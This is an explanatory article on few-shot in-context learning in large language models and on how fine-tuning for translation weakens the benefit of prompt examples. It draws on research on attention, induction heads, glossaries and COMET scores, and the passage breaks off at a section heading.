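# Few-shot in-context learning in large language models and how further fine-tuning weakens it

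## Two ways to adapt a language model: examples in the prompt and further training

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. People who need it for a particular job, such as translating drug leaflets or drafting contracts, can adapt it in two ways. In few-shot prompting, they include a few worked examples in the prompt, which is the text they give the model. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on data for that job. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it worse at using examples in its prompt.

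### Pretraining and the prompt

Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model outputs at every position in a text a probability for each token that might follow. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers, also called parameters, that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text of n tokens s₁ to sₙ it is

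loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

A correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model.

All a base model does is continue a text. The text that a user supplies for it to continue is the prompt, and a well-chosen prompt can make the desired answer the most probable continuation. Here is a complete one for translation:

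```
Translate English into German.

English: Store the vial in the refrigerator.
German: Die Durchstechflasche im Kühlschrank lagern.

English: Discard the vial after 28 days.
German: Die Durchstechflasche nach 28 Tagen entsorgen.

English: Shake the vial before use.
German:
```

The everyday German word for a vial is *Fläschchen*, but the two solved pairs use *Durchstechflasche*, the term in German package leaflets. They also put instructions in the infinitive. If the model follows both patterns, it will continue with "Die Durchstechflasche vor Gebrauch schütteln."

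Each solved pair is a prompt example (many papers call it a demonstration). A prompt with two examples is 2-shot, and one with k examples is k-shot. A prompt with only the instruction and the last sentence would be zero-shot. In-context learning is adapting to a task from examples or other information in the prompt, such as a glossary pasted above the sentence, without changing the weights.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made few-shot prompting prominent with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The developers of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, had already tried specifying tasks through the prompt, but the model scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3 scored 14.6% on the same set without examples and 29.9% with them. For each test item, Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from the task's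 training set, using as many as fit within the model's 2,048-token limit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, another quiz set, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

Translation from French into English improved more. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a human translation, GPT-3 got 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. A single sentence pair could not have taught the model enough French to explain the first jump, so the example must have helped in some other way. Scores on some tasks hardly changed. On the Winograd test, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 got 88.3% without examples and 88.6% with them. Larger models have long since beaten all these scores, but the method is still used.

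### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on new examples. For translation, each example pairs a source sentence with the translation the model should produce. The training software computes the loss on the tokens of that translation, then the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over batches of examples, often for several passes through the data, until the desired outputs become probable.

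Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted model is as large as the original. A copy of GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. Where the original layer computed W₀x from its input x, the adapted layer computes

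W₀x + BAx

up to a constant that scales the second term. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the base model. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 with r set to 4, the file they had to save for each task shrank to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would fit into about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

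Even though the original weights W₀ are frozen, a model with a LoRA adapter attached can lose old abilities just as a fully fine-tuned one can, because every input passes through the sum W₀ + BA. Removing the adapter restores the base model.

The content of the training data matters as much as which weights are updated. Instruction tuning trains a base model on many kinds of requests paired with good responses, which makes it more like an assistant. Narrow fine-tuning uses one task, domain or output format. A training set that contains only translation requests is narrow, even if every request is phrased as an instruction.

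Either kind of further training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability as it trains on something new. The loss function covers only the new examples, so it does not penalise an update that damages an older skill that depends on the same weights. Engineers often respond by making smaller updates. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) took this approach when they converted a pretrained multilingual model into a metric for translation quality. They froze the pretrained part for the first pass through the data, then trained it at a low learning rate to avoid forgetting.

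### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

Fine-tuning produces in-weights learning, which stores the task in the model's parameters so that the model needs no examples when someone uses it. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes information stored in the weights during training from information given in the input when the model is used. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book exam.

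Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, but only once, during training. Prompt examples take little work to set up, but the model has to process them with each request. Twenty sentence pairs of 60 tokens each add 1,200 tokens to a request that might otherwise have had 40. The examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt, so a user has to include them every time, even for a task that never changes. This is convenient when the task changes daily, because the user can swap the examples in seconds. A change to the weights lasts until someone trains the model again or removes the adapter.

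Fine-tuning also usually needs more data. Brown and colleagues say it typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Later models needed fewer. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) give a range of hundreds to thousands for good generalisation in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

A model can learn different abilities from the same data depending on whether it is fine-tuned on the data or given it in the prompt. In one test, Lampinen and colleagues used short descriptions of invented celebrities. Some names appeared in the training data only before their descriptions, and the model then had to pick the right name when given the description first. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got almost none right after fine-tuning on these sentences, but nearly all right with the whole training set in its prompt.

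Ghosh and colleagues found a different ranking of the two methods on strings from artificial grammars, which have syntax but no meaning. Across 18 open models, fine-tuning was generally better than in-context learning at telling new grammatical strings from faulty ones when the grammar stayed the same, and the two did equally well when it changed. So neither method is better on every task, and much of the disagreement may arise because reversing a stated fact is a different task from learning a grammar.

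### Attention

Prompt examples can affect an answer only through attention, the one operation in a transformer (the network design behind these models) that moves information between token positions. Each position holds a vector x, a list of numbers that represents the token and what the network has gathered about it so far. Three weight matrices turn x into a query W_q x, a key W_k x and a value W_v x. To update a position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of each earlier position, which gives one number per pair. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and the network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. A fourth matrix, W_o, maps this sum back into the position's vector. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much each earlier token counts, and the value and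 output matrices determine what it contributes. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. In the vial prompt, a head could give a large weight to *Durchstechflasche* when the model is about to produce the German for "vial".

Theorists often study a simpler version of attention. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) leave out softmax, which gives linear attention, and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix, Q. They can do this because the dot product of the key at position j with the query at position i is xⱼᵀ(W_kᵀW_q)xᵢ, which depends on the two matrices only through their product. That leaves two matrices to analyse, Q and a value matrix V.

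### Measuring the benefit of examples

Few-shot gain is a model's few-shot score minus its own zero-shot score on the same test. For GPT-3 on TriviaQA it was 71.2 − 64.3, or 6.9 points. The gain is hard to interpret without both scores, because it can fall just because the zero-shot score has risen. Suppose a base model scores 0.70 on translation without examples and 0.80 with five, and a fine-tuned version scores 0.84 both ways. The gain has dropped from 0.10 to zero, but the translations are better. If the fine-tuned version instead scored 0.84 without examples and 0.78 with five, the examples would be lowering its score, and it would also do worse with them than the base model did.

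In the translation experiments, those scores come mainly from COMET. Older metrics such as BLEU count the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores lower. COMET uses a pretrained multilingual model to convert the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference into vectors. A small network then predicts from these vectors how human judges would rate the translation. Rei and colleagues trained COMET on existing human ratings.

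The widely used 2022 version of COMET runs from 0 to 1, but even empty output can score well above 0. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a real system's English-to-German translations at 0.837 and a file of empty lines at 0.335. Small differences can matter. On the data in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), a gap of about 0.006 between two systems corresponded to roughly 80% agreement with human raters on which was better. Comparisons are safest within a single study, since outdated software gave the same German translations 0.796 instead of 0.837.

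### Why users want both

Translation firms have good reason to want a model that is well trained and still responsive to its prompt. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization* (Di Rosa, 2026) describes clients in computing, law, finance and the life sciences who supply their own glossaries of approved translations. The firm must use these terms verbatim, and a single wrong one can breach a contract. Such errors may barely change an average quality score. Two versions of Di Rosa's system differed by 0.4 points on chrF, a measure of character overlap, but one rendered 98.4% of glossary terms correctly and the other 93.9%.

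Fine-tuning could raise the general standard for all clients at once. It suits client-specific requirements less well, because the firm would need a separate adapter for each client, enough approved translations to train it, and a new training run whenever a client changed a term. With prompting, the firm can make such changes immediately. In *Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 translated better with randomly chosen sentence pairs in its prompt than with none, and better still with pairs similar to the sentence being translated. Di Rosa's system uses no fine-tuned model and supplies the glossary in the prompt at every stage.

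If a model is fine-tuned once for translation in general, adding each client's examples to the prompt can make its translations worse. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that their fine-tuned models translated better without examples than the base model did with them. But adding examples made the fine-tuned models worse, especially on specialised text, where examples ought to help most. This is surprising because the training had made the models better translators and, since its prompts contained no examples, had not taught them that examples were wrong or misleading.

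## How a few examples bring out specialised terminology and style

German documents that accompany medicines in the EU render "undesirable effects" as *Nebenwirkungen*. A model that translates the English phrase word for word will write *unerwünschte Wirkungen*. Both are good German and appear in medical texts, but a company that has to match its approved leaflets needs *Nebenwirkungen* every time. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives a similar example from software. Spanish-speaking developers use the English term "pull request" for a proposed change to a program's code, but a translation system may translate it as *solicitud de extracción*.

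Prompt examples can lead a model to the right term in two ways. If one of them contains "undesirable effects" and its German translation, *Nebenwirkungen*, the model can copy the translation from the prompt. If none contains the phrase but all come from medicine leaflets, the model may recognise the kind of text and use the vocabulary it learned for such texts in pretraining.

Copying can supply a term from the prompt even if a client invented it last week. Recognition can bring out hundreds of terms that no example mentions, as well as features of style such as formal address, but it cannot supply a term that was absent from the pretraining data. A prompt full of similar sentences usually allows both, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell which one caused the improvement.

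### Recognising the kind of text

*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) treats recognition as statistical inference. Most documents keep to one subject and style throughout, so a model in pretraining can predict later tokens better if it infers from the earlier ones what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a latent concept. When the prompt is a series of solved examples, the model uses the same inference to identify what they have in common, which is the task.

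Let x be the new source sentence, y a possible translation and t a task, such as "translate into German in the style of a medicine leaflet". Then

P(y | examples, x) = ∫ P(y | t, x) P(t | examples, x) dt

P(t | examples, x) is the probability of each task t given the prompt, and P(y | t, x) is the probability of the translation y if t is the task. The integral averages P(y | t, x) over all tasks, weighted by P(t | examples, x). On this account, examples change only the weights and don't teach the model how to carry out any of the tasks.

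A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can work. Suppose there are only two tasks, translation into leaflet German and translation into everyday German, and leaflet style has a probability of 0.1 before any examples. Suppose also that each example is five times as probable under leaflet style as under everyday style. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds of leaflet style by five. One example raises the odds from 0.11 (0.1/0.9) to 0.56, and so raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.36 (0.56/1.56).

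Suppose the model writes *Nebenwirkungen* with probability 0.95 in leaflet style and 0.20 in everyday style. After one example, the formula gives a probability of 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.47.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of leaflet style | Probability of leaflet style | Probability of *Nebenwirkungen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
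| 3 | 13.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

If *unerwünschte Wirkungen* is the only alternative and the software always outputs the more probable wording, the first example makes no visible difference and the second changes the translation. None of the examples needs to contain the term.

In practice, the factor of five would vary by example. A sentence about injecting a drug would raise the odds of leaflet style considerably, because it is much more typical of leaflets than of everyday German. "Please read this carefully" could come from almost anywhere and would barely change the odds, and a chatty sentence from a film could lower them. If the model's training data contained no leaflet German, leaflet style would start with a probability near zero, and a few examples would not raise it much.

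Xie and colleagues proved their result for a simplified kind of pretraining data and tested it on small models trained on artificial text. In their experiments, the order of the examples affected the results, whereas the simple calculation above predicts that order is irrelevant because it multiplies the same factors in any order. In some cases the models also did better with no examples than with a few, so examples can lower a model's score even when it has not been fine-tuned.

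The formula also does not specify how a network would carry out the inference. The network may do so partly through function vectors, which represent the task and are sums of the outputs of certain attention heads. Researchers understand the mechanism for copying in more detail.

### Copying with induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair makes B more probable as the next token. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits *Nebenwirkungen* into *Neben* and *wirkungen*, an example in the prompt contains the word, and the model has just written *Neben* in its own translation. The pair then helps the model copy *wirkungen* in three steps.

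1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position before it, and adds information about that token to the current vector. The vector at *wirkungen* in the example now also records that *Neben* came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the *Neben* that the model has just written. This query matches the keys of positions whose preceding token was *Neben*. Its dot product with the key at *wirkungen* is therefore large, and softmax gives that position most of the weight.
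3. The induction head's value and output matrices carry the identity of *wirkungen* to the current position, where it raises the probability of *wirkungen* as the next token.

The induction head depends on the earlier head, without which the key at *wirkungen* would hold no information about the preceding token. The circuit therefore needs two layers. According to a teaching chapter from Bau Lab, Chris Olah of Anthropic first noticed the circuit in a model with two attention layers.

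This explains how the model finishes the word, but starting it is harder, because the model has to connect "undesirable effects" in the new English sentence with the same phrase in the example, and then find the corresponding German, perhaps ten tokens further on. Matching the last token exactly doesn't help with this. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a larger model that match more loosely. When a text repeats the same sentences in several languages, such a head attends to the corresponding place in another language's version. Such heads could supply the first token of a term, and ordinary induction could supply the rest.

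In the models Olsson and colleagues examined, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Disabling the heads in small models reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two developed together. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier it is for a model to predict tokens late in a long text than tokens near its start, which is broader than few-shot gain. Simple repetition improves that measure, so a good score does not guarantee that a model can use a translation example.

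Copying is easier to see in the translations themselves. Reinauer, Simianer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Machine Translation Models Can Learn to be Few-shot Learners*, looked at product descriptions from the shoe maker Asics that differed from an earlier description by one word. One sentence began "Strive for every point in the women's" and named a tennis shoe, while the earlier one had "men's". They gave the earlier sentence and its German translation to a small translation model that they had trained on Asics text and trained to use examples. The model repeated the earlier translation with *Damen* in place of *Herren*. Across all such sentences, its output matched the reference translation exactly 74.6% of the time. The figure was 57.1% for a model trained on Asics text alone, with no example to copy, and 1.7% for a model with neither kind of training. This last model translated the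 tennis shoe sentence into readable German, but worded it differently from the company's own translation.

A general model copies less consistently. In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to split a source sentence into fragments and translate each one, using similar sentence pairs as a guide. When a source fragment appeared word for word in one of those pairs, the model used the exact wording from the pair's translation about 70% of the time. Some of its other translations may still have been correct, because a German phrase can change its endings with its role in the sentence.

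### Whether the examples have to be correct

If examples only identified the task, errors in them should do little harm. Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using classification and multiple-choice tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones from the same set, accuracy barely fell. Showing the model which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out a reply mattered more than giving correct answers. A post from the Stanford AI Lab combines these experiments with the theory of Xie and colleagues, and describes in-context learning as locating a concept that the model acquired in pretraining.

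Lecture slides from Princeton University list three things a model has to work out from a few-shot prompt: what the inputs are like, what the outputs are like, and how to get from one to the other. Replacing the answers in the examples with random ones removes only the information about the third. When the task is to classify reviews, the model can draw on pretraining instead, which included plenty of text connecting words like "dreadful" with a bad opinion.

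Translation examples carry more information than that. If we shuffled the German halves of ten leaflet examples, so that each English sentence was followed by the translation of a different one, the prompt would still be full of leaflet German, and the model might still recognise the style. But the German below "undesirable effects" might be about storing the product in a refrigerator, and copying from it would produce nonsense. Min and colleagues' tests could not reveal this damage, because an answer such as "positive" contains no terminology.

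Their result is therefore good evidence that models can recognise a familiar task from flawed examples, but it does not show that models learn nothing new from a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues provide a counterexample, in which models used strings in the prompt to judge new strings from artificial grammars that they cannot have met in pretraining. Specialised translation usually involves both recognising what is familiar and learning something new. The model has already learned German and probably leaflet style, but it may need the prompt to learn a particular client's preferences.

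### Choosing similar examples

Both routes give a reason to choose examples that resemble the new sentence, since these are more likely to contain its terms and are better guides to its style. Translators have long worked this way with a translation memory, a database of approved sentence pairs that they search for close matches.

Agrawal and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*. They ranked candidate examples by the word sequences each shared with the sentence to be translated. The best matches improved the translations, but a single unrelated, noisy example could ruin the output.

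Later systems often search by meaning. Moslem, Haque and Way (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Adaptive Machine Translation*, tested this on 10,000 medical sentences in Spanish, with a separate collection of 50,000 sentence pairs to search. A small multilingual network converted each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. For each test sentence, the software found the pair whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity. The prompt contained that one pair and the sentence to translate into English.

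This single example helped both ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-weight model that Moslem and colleagues first tested without fine-tuning. It did not help NLLB, a model built for translation but trained mainly on individual sentences. When the researchers put the similar pair in front of the new sentence and its translation, NLLB's COMET score fell from 66.5 to 64.6.

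Reinauer and colleagues tested Falcon-40B, a base model with 40 billion weights, on English-to-German translation with one, two or five similar example pairs. BLEU rose from 42.4 with one pair to 50.1 with five on medical text, and from 45.4 to 50.5 on legal text. On film subtitles, it rose by less than a point. The closest subtitle examples were poorer matches, about twice as far from the test sentences by cosine distance as the medical ones. Subtitles also have little fixed terminology, so even a good match may offer less to reuse.

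More recently, Bouthors and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 16 test sets that cover five language pairs and subjects from law to the Koran. Qwen3-8B is a smaller model from the same family as the one that picked out fragments. They gave it up to three similar examples, without fine-tuning it, and turned off its option to reason at length before answering.

| Model and text | Similar examples | BLEU | COMET × 100 |
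|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Spanish-to-English medical (Moslem and colleagues) | 0 → 1 | 44.7 → 48.3 | 74.5 → 80.3 |
| Mistral 7B, same text | 0 → 1 | 42.9 → 47.4 | 69.6 → 76.4 |
| Falcon-40B, English-to-German medical (Reinauer and colleagues) | 1 → 5 | 42.4 → 50.1 | 80.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 test sets (Bouthors and colleagues) | 0 → 3 | 28.6 → 36.0 | 82.3 → 82.1 |

Qwen's BLEU score rose by 7.4 points while its COMET score hardly changed. With a single example, COMET dropped to 79.9 before recovering. A likely reason is that examples help a model match the exact wording of the reference, which raises BLEU, while a change from *unerwünschte Wirkungen* to *Nebenwirkungen* may barely affect COMET. Falcon's medical results fit this explanation. With five examples, it scored 50.1 on BLEU, against 43.5 for Reinauer and colleagues' unadapted translation model, but both scored about 0.840 on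 COMET.

MetricX, a third metric, estimates errors, so lower scores are better. Across the 16 sets, it improved from 7.43 to 2.10. On a further set, from the GNOME desktop software, three examples raised Qwen's BLEU score from 44.6 to 57.4, but COMET stayed almost the same and MetricX got slightly worse. Examples clearly moved this model's wording closer to that of each field. Whether they also improved its translations in other ways depends on the metric and the text.

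For a firm with a fixed vocabulary, a direct count of correct terms is a better test than any of these metrics.

### Putting a glossary in the prompt

The simplest way to supply terminology is to put a glossary above the text, with pairs such as "undesirable effects = Nebenwirkungen". According to Reinauer and colleagues, earlier work by Moslem's group showed that GPT-3.5 could adapt to both glossary terms and sentence pairs. A glossary is far shorter than a set of full examples, but it reveals little about style.

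Using a glossary takes more than copying its entries, because they normally give the dictionary form of a word, and in many languages that form changes in a sentence. The instructions for the terminology contest at WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, include a Polish example. The glossary gives *wał rozrządu* for "camshaft", but a correct translation needs *wału rozrządu* in some sentences and *wale rozrządu* in others.

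Teams in the contest translate each text three times: with no glossary, with a glossary of technical terms, and with a glossary of ordinary words picked at random from the text. The random glossary is a control, because extra vocabulary of any kind might improve a translation. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes an entry from the previous year that shows why the control is useful. Two general-purpose models with four billion weights each, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, used the required translation for about 40 to 55% of the technical terms and 77 to 96% of the random words. Most of the random words were common ones for which the model would probably have chosen the listed translation anyway.

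The same problem affects technical glossaries. Liao and Melero built a training set largely from documents of the European Medicines Agency. When their translation model, SalamandraTA, first translated this material without a glossary, it produced every required term in 47.5% of the corpus. A high term score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its glossary, unless it is compared with the model's score without one.

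They then tested whether these easy cases were useful for training. In each run they added 76,000 translation requests with glossaries to the model's other training data, and varied only the share of hard cases, in which the model had missed at least one term. On the 2025 contest's test set, the trained model produced 78.7% of the required terms when none of the added requests were hard, and 89.9% when all of them were. The model has little need for the glossary in an easy case, because the right term is already its most probable choice. Filtering for hard cases improved on a random sample of the corpus by only 1.3 points, since the random sample also contained many hard cases.

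The best systems now score very well on this kind of test. In the 2025 contest, which supplied the relevant terms with each passage, the leading entry produced 99.1% of them when translating from English into Spanish, German and Russian. The 2026 contest was harder, with documents of about 2,000 words and one large glossary for the whole collection. The target languages for this track were Polish and Basque. The top eight of 22 entries still scored between 93.4% and 95.7%, close to the 96.4% of the human reference translations.

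Those figures are for complete systems, which do a good deal of processing outside the model. Liao and Melero's entry, which scored 94.2%, split each document into pieces of roughly 500 words and gave the model only the glossary entries that occurred in each piece. A long list of irrelevant terms would have taken up space and, in their view, diluted the model's attention. However, if the filtering software fails to recognise an inflected form of a term, the model never receives its translation.

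Results on English-to-Turkish scientific text are less encouraging. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest built on 3,300 sentence pairs and 10,157 term pairs that experts had checked. The baselines were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. A fine-tuned model with only four billion weights beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations using a glossary. But according to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), models were still well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology. Turkish builds long words out of many endings, and there is less Turkish text to learn from than German or Spanish, so a near-perfect score in one language pair may not carry over to another.

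Using the right term sometimes makes a sentence read worse. One glossary in the 2026 contest gave *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" that follows the glossary must repeat the term. Liao and Melero used CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no human reference, to score this version and one that varied the second mention. The varied version scored 0.13 higher. A system that keeps the translation with the best quality score can therefore remove terms a client asked for. Liao and Melero's own system accepted an edit only if it raised the CometKiwi score without reducing the number of correct terms.

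In 2026 WMT also added a track without a glossary. Teams receive sample sentences with their translations, then translate other documents in the same terminology and style. They may extract a glossary from the samples first or put the samples straight into the prompt. This closely resembles how a translation firm uses a client's past work, and it tests copying and recognition together.

### Where base models go wrong

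A base model is unreliable at translation even when its prompt contains good examples, and some of its failures are the reason many people fine-tune a model.

Few-shot translation can be very sensitive to the choice of examples. The same model may translate a sentence well after one set and badly after another, so it is hard to judge the model from a single trial. Alves and colleagues drew five examples at random for each test sentence so that no one lucky or unlucky set could decide the result. This measures average performance fairly, but it gives the model less help than searching for similar sentences would.

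Without examples, a base model may not translate at all. Reinauer and colleagues gave Falcon-40B an English sentence followed by "German:" and found that the output tended to be entirely made up. Alves and colleagues found that Meta's base model LLaMA also did far worse without examples than with them, especially when translating out of English. They suspect that this was because most of its pretraining text was English. In *Investigating the translation performance of a large multilingual language model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) found that the base model BLOOM often answered in the wrong language without examples, and that a few examples largely fixed this. On the latent-task account, a bare prompt leaves too many kinds of document possible, and even one solved pair rules most of them out. That could also explain why the first example raised GPT-3's French-to-English score so much.

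Other errors come after a correct translation. Pretraining doesn't teach a base model to stop after the last German word. After two or three solved pairs, the most natural continuation is another English sentence with its German translation, so the model invents one and keeps going. Alves and colleagues removed this extra text from LLaMA's output by deleting everything after the first line break. Moslem and colleagues set Mistral to stop as soon as it produced a line break. Both methods work for single sentences, but they would cut off a translation that needs several lines, such as a list of side effects.

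## What happened when translation models were fine-tuned

Two studies of models from 2023 provide the main evidence that fine-tuning can impair a translation model's ability to use examples. Alves and colleagues fine-tuned models, then tested them with and without examples in the prompt. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) tested models on the same few-shot prompts before and after fine-tuning. Both teams found that this ability declined, and both reduced the decline by changing the training data.

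### General training, specialised tests

Alves and colleagues started with two LLaMA base models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on general text, including European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and web pages, in English and five other languages (Dutch, French, German, Portuguese and Russian). After filtering out poor translations, they kept 250,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. Each training prompt contained an instruction and one sentence to translate, with no example translations.

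On the 7B model, LoRA reached almost the same COMET scores as full fine-tuning while training 134 million weights instead of 6.7 billion, so all the later experiments used LoRA. After training on just 2,000 translations, the model did better without examples than the base model did with five. It also stopped at the end of each translation, so the output didn't need trimming.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the gain from few-shot examples. On a general test set, averaged over ten translation directions, the 7B base model scored 0.784 on COMET without examples and 0.857 with five. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.862 without examples and 0.861 with five. The gain fell from 0.073 to about zero, mainly because the zero-shot score rose so much, though the five-shot score also rose slightly.

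Specialised text is a harder test because general training may not have covered its terms and style. Alves and colleagues tested the models on medical and legal documents, COVID-19 information, and chat messages. The table shows the 7B model's average COMET scores after the usual training and after training with examples in the prompts.

| Test text | Usual training, no examples | Usual training, five examples | Trained with examples, no examples | Trained with examples, five examples |
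|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Medical | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Legal | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| COVID-19 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Chat | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.869 |

After the usual fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt lowered the average score in every field. Legal text had the largest drop, with German-to-English translation falling from 0.841 to 0.827. The drop was much smaller for the 13B model, whose legal average fell from 0.841 to 0.839. Its general average did not fall, and examples improved its chat translations into German and French. Alves and colleagues saw a clearer decline at this size when they scored the translations with CometKiwi instead.

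All of these models had LoRA adapters on top of frozen weights, so freezing the original weights did not prevent the loss.

### Rare but serious failures

Average scores can hide large changes in individual translations. Alves and colleagues compared each translation made without examples with the one made with five. Most COMET scores barely changed, but a few rose or fell sharply. Sometimes the examples fixed a translation. When asked to put "May I take your order number please?" into German, the 7B model repeated the English without examples but produced German with five.

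In other cases, adding examples ruined an acceptable translation. The model gave a reasonable Portuguese translation of an English sentence about rising racist abuse of Chinese and other Asian people in Britain and the United States when it had no examples. When given five, it instead produced a Portuguese sentence about longer school holidays in Turkmenistan.

Alves and colleagues counted such failures by looking for sentences whose translation scored above 30 on BLEU without examples and below 3 with them. They called these failures hallucinations, a common term for output that has little to do with the source. The model had often copied the source sentence or one of the examples.

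| Model and training | General | Medical | Legal | COVID-19 | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, usual training | 0.12% | 1.09% | 2.70% | 0.60% | 1.80% |
| 7B, trained with examples | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 13B, usual training | 0.02% | 0.29% | 0.48% | 0.04% | 0.51% |
| 13B, trained with examples | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

These failures could explain most of the drop in the legal average. Suppose a hallucination scores 0.35, close to what Zouhar and colleagues measured for a file of empty lines, and replaces a translation that would have scored 0.82. If this happens to 2.7% of sentences, the average falls by 0.027 × 0.47, or about 0.013, compared with a measured fall of 0.015. For medical text, the same calculation gives 0.005, again close to the measured fall. The estimate is rough but fits the sentence-by-sentence comparison. Examples seem to have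 made little difference to most translations and made a few much worse.

### Adding examples to the training prompts

Alves and colleagues' remedy was to train on prompts like the ones the model would later receive. For each training sentence, they picked a number from 0 to 5, with equal probability, and put that many solved examples from a separate pool in the prompt. In another version, half the prompts had no examples, instead of about a sixth, and the results were similar but slightly worse. The layout of the prompt hardly mattered, as three different layouts gave COMET scores within 0.001 of each other.

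With this training, the 7B model's legal hallucination rate fell from 2.70% to 0.05%, and examples no longer lowered its average score in any field. Its scores without examples (zero-shot) also rose slightly.

Some translations show the model taking terms from its prompt. In a German legal text, the abbreviation *GVO* stands for genetically modified organisms. The model left *GVO* untranslated when it had no examples, but with examples it wrote "GMOs", as the reference translation did. With examples, it also corrected the heading of a European regulation from "(EG) No 538/2000 OF THE COMMISSION" to "COMMISSION REGULATION (EC) No 538/2000".

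On average, though, the examples added only 0.001 on legal text and 0.003 on chat. These scores support the conclusion that examples stopped doing harm and sometimes helped, which is more modest than Alves and colleagues' claim that the original few-shot ability was recovered. They drew their examples at random, and closer matches to the text being translated might have helped more.

Including examples in the training prompts does not always prevent fine-tuning from hurting a model's performance. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning slightly lowered a model's scores on translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, whether or not the training prompts contained examples.

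### Formality, technical text and context

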